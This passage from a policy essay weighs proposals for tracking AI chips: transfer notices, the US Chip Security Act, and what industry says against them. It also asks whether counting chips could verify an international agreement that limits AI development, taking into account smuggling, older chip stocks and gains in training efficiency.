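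Grunewald and Fist (2025) make a more modest proposal in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the CNAS paper behind the earlier smuggling estimate. Companies would notify BIS, the US export control agency, whenever they exported or re-exported a controlled chip or transferred its ownership. BIS could require this under its existing powers. The notices would improve the figures for American chips abroad, but not for chips inside the United States or chips that China makes.

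Grunewald and Fist argue that chip companies often don't know where their products end up, and that the law gives them little reason to find out. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation.

Other proposals would put such reports in a permanent registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of the most advanced chips. Each chip could carry a unique digital ID. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds routine audits by certified outsiders, because a registry without credible checks could become "symbolic rather than operational".

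### The Chip Security Act and official registries

No government appears to keep a registry of individual AI chips. China's ministry surveys computing centres, and BIS collects information from companies that apply for export licences, but neither produces a list of who owns each chip.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, could produce part of such a list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. Negotiations were still under way on 18 November, when Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*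 (2026) that the final text would probably come in December.

In the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose on-site audits or inventories, which would count the chips at each approved destination. It could instead choose a system in which chips signal their location, which would help find smuggled chips but would produce a complete count only if every chip had to respond.

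Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so an owner could prepare for a visit by moving chips. The bill also covers only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so even a perfect inventory of them would leave out the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports. The Senate had passed it by 22 May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but it still needed the House's approval.

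### Industry's objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". If his account is accurate, the main obstacle to tracking isn't technical. However, this is one supporter's account of a conversation, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

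The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects for a different reason. It says location verification would add weaknesses to the chips and could compromise the systems that run on them, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the signalling method protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. It also argues that American companies could sell more chips abroad if officials could confirm where the chips were. Even if both points are right, attackers might still be able to exploit the new feature.

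These objections mostly concern new functions inside the chip. They are much weaker against transfer notices and serial-number inventories, which companies could compile largely from records they already keep.

### The case for using a chip balance in an international agreement

Suppose that countries agreed to limit AI development and wanted assurance that nobody was running a secret project. The argument that a chip balance could provide it has five premises:

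1. Few plants make AI chips.
2. Inspectors can count what those plants produce.
3. Inspectors can follow each chip to an owner.
4. Governments can find the chips made before counting began.
5. A dangerous undeclared project would need many chips.

If all five hold, a dangerous secret project would leave a noticeable number of chips unaccounted for.

#### Few plants make AI chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Most AI chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. Taiwan's diplomatic status would complicate inspections, but Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

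The main problem for this premise is China's own chip production, for which outside estimates differ widely. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring is still feasible. Under their draft agreement, China would be a founding member, and any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Shavit writes that other countries could detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers.

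The first reply works only if China joins and admits inspectors. The second weakens as China learns to build its own machines. Without China's cooperation, a balance would be least reliable for China, one of the two countries that matter most to the agreement.

#### Inspectors can count what the plants produce

Chip companies have good commercial reasons to keep production figures secret, since output and yields reveal costs and customers' plans. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips are doing, which could expose a developer's models and algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To limit what companies reveal, Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of sales records instead of all of them.

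Yields would be hard to keep secret from inspectors. If 65 of every 100 dies work but the factory reports 60, it can remove five good dies, nearly 8% of its real output, by recording them as scrap. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the scrap as well as the finished chips, and would learn the true yield.

A less intrusive check would be to count memory stacks, because a stolen die is of little use for AI without memory. But a designer could switch to another kind of memory, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950PR.

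Companies already count their own output, so this premise is sound if they let inspectors see enough of their records. The disagreement is over how much commercial information they should have to disclose.

#### Inspectors can follow each chip to an owner

Smugglers have used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to reports that Grunewald and Fist cite. In 2025, BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Records alone would probably fail under those conditions.

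Shavit's rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip would give resellers a reason to check their customers. It would work less well against a government running a secret project itself, since that government could protect the reseller and falsify its records. Because a cheat will look for the weakest check, Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

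A chip balance could help rule out secret chips but not secret work on declared ones, because even a perfect ownership register wouldn't show who was using the chips or for what. Data-centre operators could keep a second register of the work they run, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a simple version would be easy to falsify. For example, an operator could list one large training run as several smaller jobs.

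#### Governments can find the older chips

Registering only new chips would leave out those that already existed at the end of 2025, the equivalent of roughly 22 million H100s. Scher and colleagues would look for the largest groups of chips first, checking owners' declarations against several years of sales records from chip and server makers. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, so the table also shows how quickly each group could reach that limit.

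| Group size (H100e) | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Value of sales records to domestic authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 days | High |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | High |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | High |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Limited |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Limited |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

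Shavit warns that the system could miss training runs small enough to be done on older chips that governments can't locate. If owners hid 1% of the 2025 stock, or 220,000 H100e, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. That is more than 1,000 times the draft's limit.

Scher and colleagues argue that old, unmonitored chips would remain a risk even if new production soon made them a negligible share of the total, because the risk depends on how many there are. Wear wouldn't eliminate the old chips quickly either. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta reported, about 137,000 of the 220,000 H100e would still be working after five years.

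A better reply is that hidden chips need power. At the wattage used earlier for H100s, 220,000 of them would draw about 320 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site. Splitting them among hundreds of small sites would make them harder to find but also harder to use for a single training run. Baker and colleagues note, however, that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful.

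Sales records make the premise plausible for big companies that bought their chips openly, but it is much weaker for chips that have already been smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China.

#### A dangerous project would need many chips

Developers keep finding ways to train AI models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year.

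Unlike the other rate, Epoch AI's measures the cost of getting answers from finished models. That cost also falls when chips become cheaper, so the rate may overstate how quickly training needs are shrinking, but it can still serve as a pessimistic case. The table starts with a project that needs 100,000 H100e today.

| Years from now | H100e needed if the requirement falls 3-fold a year | H100e needed if it falls 13-fold a year |
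|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 7,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 590 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 46 |

At the slower rate, the project would need more than 10,000 H100e, the size that intelligence agencies could probably find, for about two years. At the faster rate, it would need less than that within a year and fewer than 50 H100e after three years.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by also banning research that makes training more efficient. They argue that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. Counting chips can't show whether anyone is breaking such a ban, so the agreement would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

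Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to keep a given level of AI ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Shavit likewise expects the largest training runs to remain detectable even as smaller ones become more capable.

The value of a chip balance therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of AI ability, the balance will become less useful every year and may eventually fail. Counting chips could remain useful for much longer in preventing a secret project from overtaking the declared ones, because that project would probably need a comparable amount of computing capacity.
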